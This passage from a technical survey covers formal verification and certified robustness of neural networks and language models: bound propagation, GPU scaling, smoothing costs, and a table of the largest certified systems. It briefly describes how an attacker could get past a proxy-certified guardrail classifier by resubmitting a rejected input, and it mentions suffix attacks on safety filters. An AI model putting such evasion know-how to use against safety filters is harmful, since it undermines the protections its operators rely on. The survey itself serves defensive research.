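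The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, but a language model with eight billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, gave the transformers only two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. Each colour value may change by up to one brightness step. The team removed most images that an attack could break or a basic linear bound could easily certify, so the remaining problems are hard for their size.

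Software support is another practical limit. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a C++ implementation of IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN. On the VNN-COMP 2025 problems it supports, Luna's bounds are at least as tight as those of the leading Python library, and it takes less time overall. Luna supports convolutions, ReLU and the addition needed for residual connections, but not softmax or the multiplication of two varying quantities, so it cannot yet handle a transformer. Like most verifiers, it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs hold only up to rounding errors.

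### Splitting the proof across GPUs

A verifier could in principle run on several GPUs, as large models do. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapt two methods from large-scale training to α,β-CROWN and test them on two 48 GB GPUs.

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU half of every split matrix and half of the linear coefficients that CROWN computes from it. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. CROWN also needs the range of each ReLU's input, and computing it across two GPUs requires a lot of communication. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use IBP for these ranges instead, which loosens the bounds in deeper networks.

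In tests on three VNN-COMP networks for handwritten digits, whose layers have 256 units, the effect grew with network size. The split changed the bounds by less than a ten-millionth on the smallest network, 256×2. It moved the lower bound by up to 5.6 on 256×4 and by up to 792 on 256×6. The bounds remain sound, but a lower bound that is 792 too low on a difference between class scores is almost certainly useless.

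Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half when needed and then deletes it. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, and the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks. With eight layers of width 4,096, it fell from 16.7 GB to 10.2 GB per GPU. That network's weights take up only about 0.5 GB, so most of the memory holds data that the proof creates.

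Branch and bound increases this imbalance. α,β-CROWN keeps a separate adjustable slope for each uncertain ReLU in every case it examines. On the 256×6 network, the weights take about 1.5 MB, while the slopes take about 1.5 GB when the verifier processes 4,096 cases at once. Splitting the weights saved no memory and added 4 MB of overhead. The same happened on a CIFAR-100 residual network, where the slopes needed more than 4 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that verifiers should split the slopes across GPUs next.

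One of the VNN-COMP transformers has about 75,000 parameters, which take up 0.3 MB. Running branch and bound on it required 1 GB per GPU for just 78 cases.

For a language model, the linear coefficients alone would take an enormous amount of memory. With 512 tokens of width 4,096, one layer has 2.1 million outputs. Expressing each one in terms of the previous layer's 2.1 million outputs takes 4.4 trillion coefficients, or 17.6 TB at four bytes each. A verifier can compute them in smaller batches, which uses less memory but takes longer. A LoRA adapter barely changes the calculation, because the number of neurons stays the same.

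### The price of sampling

Smoothing needs no more memory than running the model, and its computation grows only in proportion to that of a single run. It is slow because it runs the model on many noisy copies of each prompt. For a model with eight billion parameters and a prompt of 500 tokens, one run takes about 8 × 10¹² arithmetic operations. On a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 100,000 noisy copies take about 33 minutes and 10,000 take a little over three minutes. Both are too slow for a chatbot that must certify every prompt before it answers.

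Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sound verifier that can only query a model may have to test every input in the set, so treating a model as a black box does not always make certification easier. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ texts of just five tokens. Smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies only the vote over noisy copies of the input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of runs with a proxy certificate. The proxy adds noise to an input once, runs the model and approves the prediction if the model's score is above a threshold. They set the threshold in advance, using 200 to 500 unlabelled examples of the inputs the system will receive:

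1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each example and note which ones it fails to certify.
2. Add noise to each example once and compute the proxy's score.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the examples that the full certificate did not certify.

The limit on false approvals has to allow for an attacker who changes the input before the proxy sees it. For false approvals to stay at or below 5% under ℓ2 changes of up to r, their rate on unaltered examples can be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5, and 0.08% for 0.75. Establishing a rate of 0.08% takes about 1,200 examples, which would explain why the standard version of the method has no result at a radius of 0.75. A version that samples 20,000 noisy copies of each example in advance does have a result at that radius.

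The next table compares certified accuracy with the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and the proxy approves:

| Model and permitted change | Full smoothing | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| Denoiser and BEiT-large on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| Denoiser and BEiT-large on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
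| RoBERTa on news articles, one inserted token | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa on news articles, three inserted tokens | 60.3% | 23.5% |

For ResNet-50, full smoothing took 2,000 runs per image and the proxy took 51. Fifty of those determine the label by majority vote, and the certificate takes the remaining one. If the system falls back on full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an image, it approves about as many images as full smoothing alone, but it averages 829 runs per image at radius 0.14.

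The proxy's guarantee is much weaker than that of an ordinary smoothing certificate, which applies to the particular input, apart from a small sampling error. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs are approved even though an attacker has changed the prediction. At radius 0.5, it approved 29% of the ResNet-50 images, so the guarantee would allow up to one in six approvals to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was far lower, at 0.26% of all images.

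The error rate is also an average, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that it can exceed 5% for some classes. They also note that the guarantee assumes an attacker cannot choose which clean inputs arrive. That assumption is reasonable for photographs from a camera, but someone trying to get past a guardrail classifier chooses both the harmful request and its wording. Because the method draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can also resubmit a rejected input until it passes the proxy by chance. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

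### The largest systems certified so far

The table at the end lists the largest or most demanding example of each method. None of these certificates bounds the full computation of a LoRA-adapted large language model, from a changed prompt to its answer. For models of that size, bounds on the internal computation cover only single components, while smoothing, erase-and-check and domain certification use only the model's outputs.

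Agarwal and colleagues write that existing approaches to verifying language models rely mainly on empirical probing and testing. This does not prove that nobody has produced such a certificate, but the largest vision transformer classifiers in the 2025 competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

| Method and source | System | Perturbation set | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | Image classifier, 8 million parameters | ℓ∞ radius 1/255 on 64 by 64 pixel images | 6.1% certified accuracy | About two runs per image, after certified training of all weights |
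| Linear bounds, Liu and colleagues | Transformer for film reviews, 6 layers of width 512 | The vector of one word | Radii up to 3.6 times those of an earlier method | 16 minutes per input on average |
| Conic bounds, Ataei | Single attention heads of GPT-2 small | Each token's vector moves by up to 1% of its length | Median gap of 9.8% of the output's range | 22 seconds per head for five positions |
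| Lipschitz bounds, Hu and colleagues | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet | One run per image, after training from scratch |
| Gaussian smoothing with LoRA, Deng and colleagues | Frozen ViT-L, 305 million parameters | ℓ2 radius 1 | 65.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet | 10,000 runs per image |
| Proxy certificate, Zargarbashi and colleagues | Frozen BEiT-large, 305 million parameters, with a denoiser | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 47.0% correct and approved, with a guarantee only on average | 51 runs per image |
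| Smoothing over tokens, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o as a safety detector | Replaced tokens | 2.02 tokens on average, for the detector's verdict only | One run for each noisy copy of the prompt |
| Erase-and-check, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues | Llama 2 as a safety filter | Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 92% of harmful prompts detected | Up to 21 runs per prompt |
| Domain certification, Emde and colleagues | Llama-3-8B with a second model of 184 million parameters | Any prompt | Probability of at most 10⁻⁵ for each off-topic answer tested | 15% of on-topic answers refused in a single attempt |
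| Interval bounds on training, Sosnin and colleagues | Dense layers of a small network for retinal scans | Flipped labels in batches of 6,000 scans | Guaranteed accuracy above the original model's up to about 600 flipped labels per batch | Typically less than twice the time of ordinary training |
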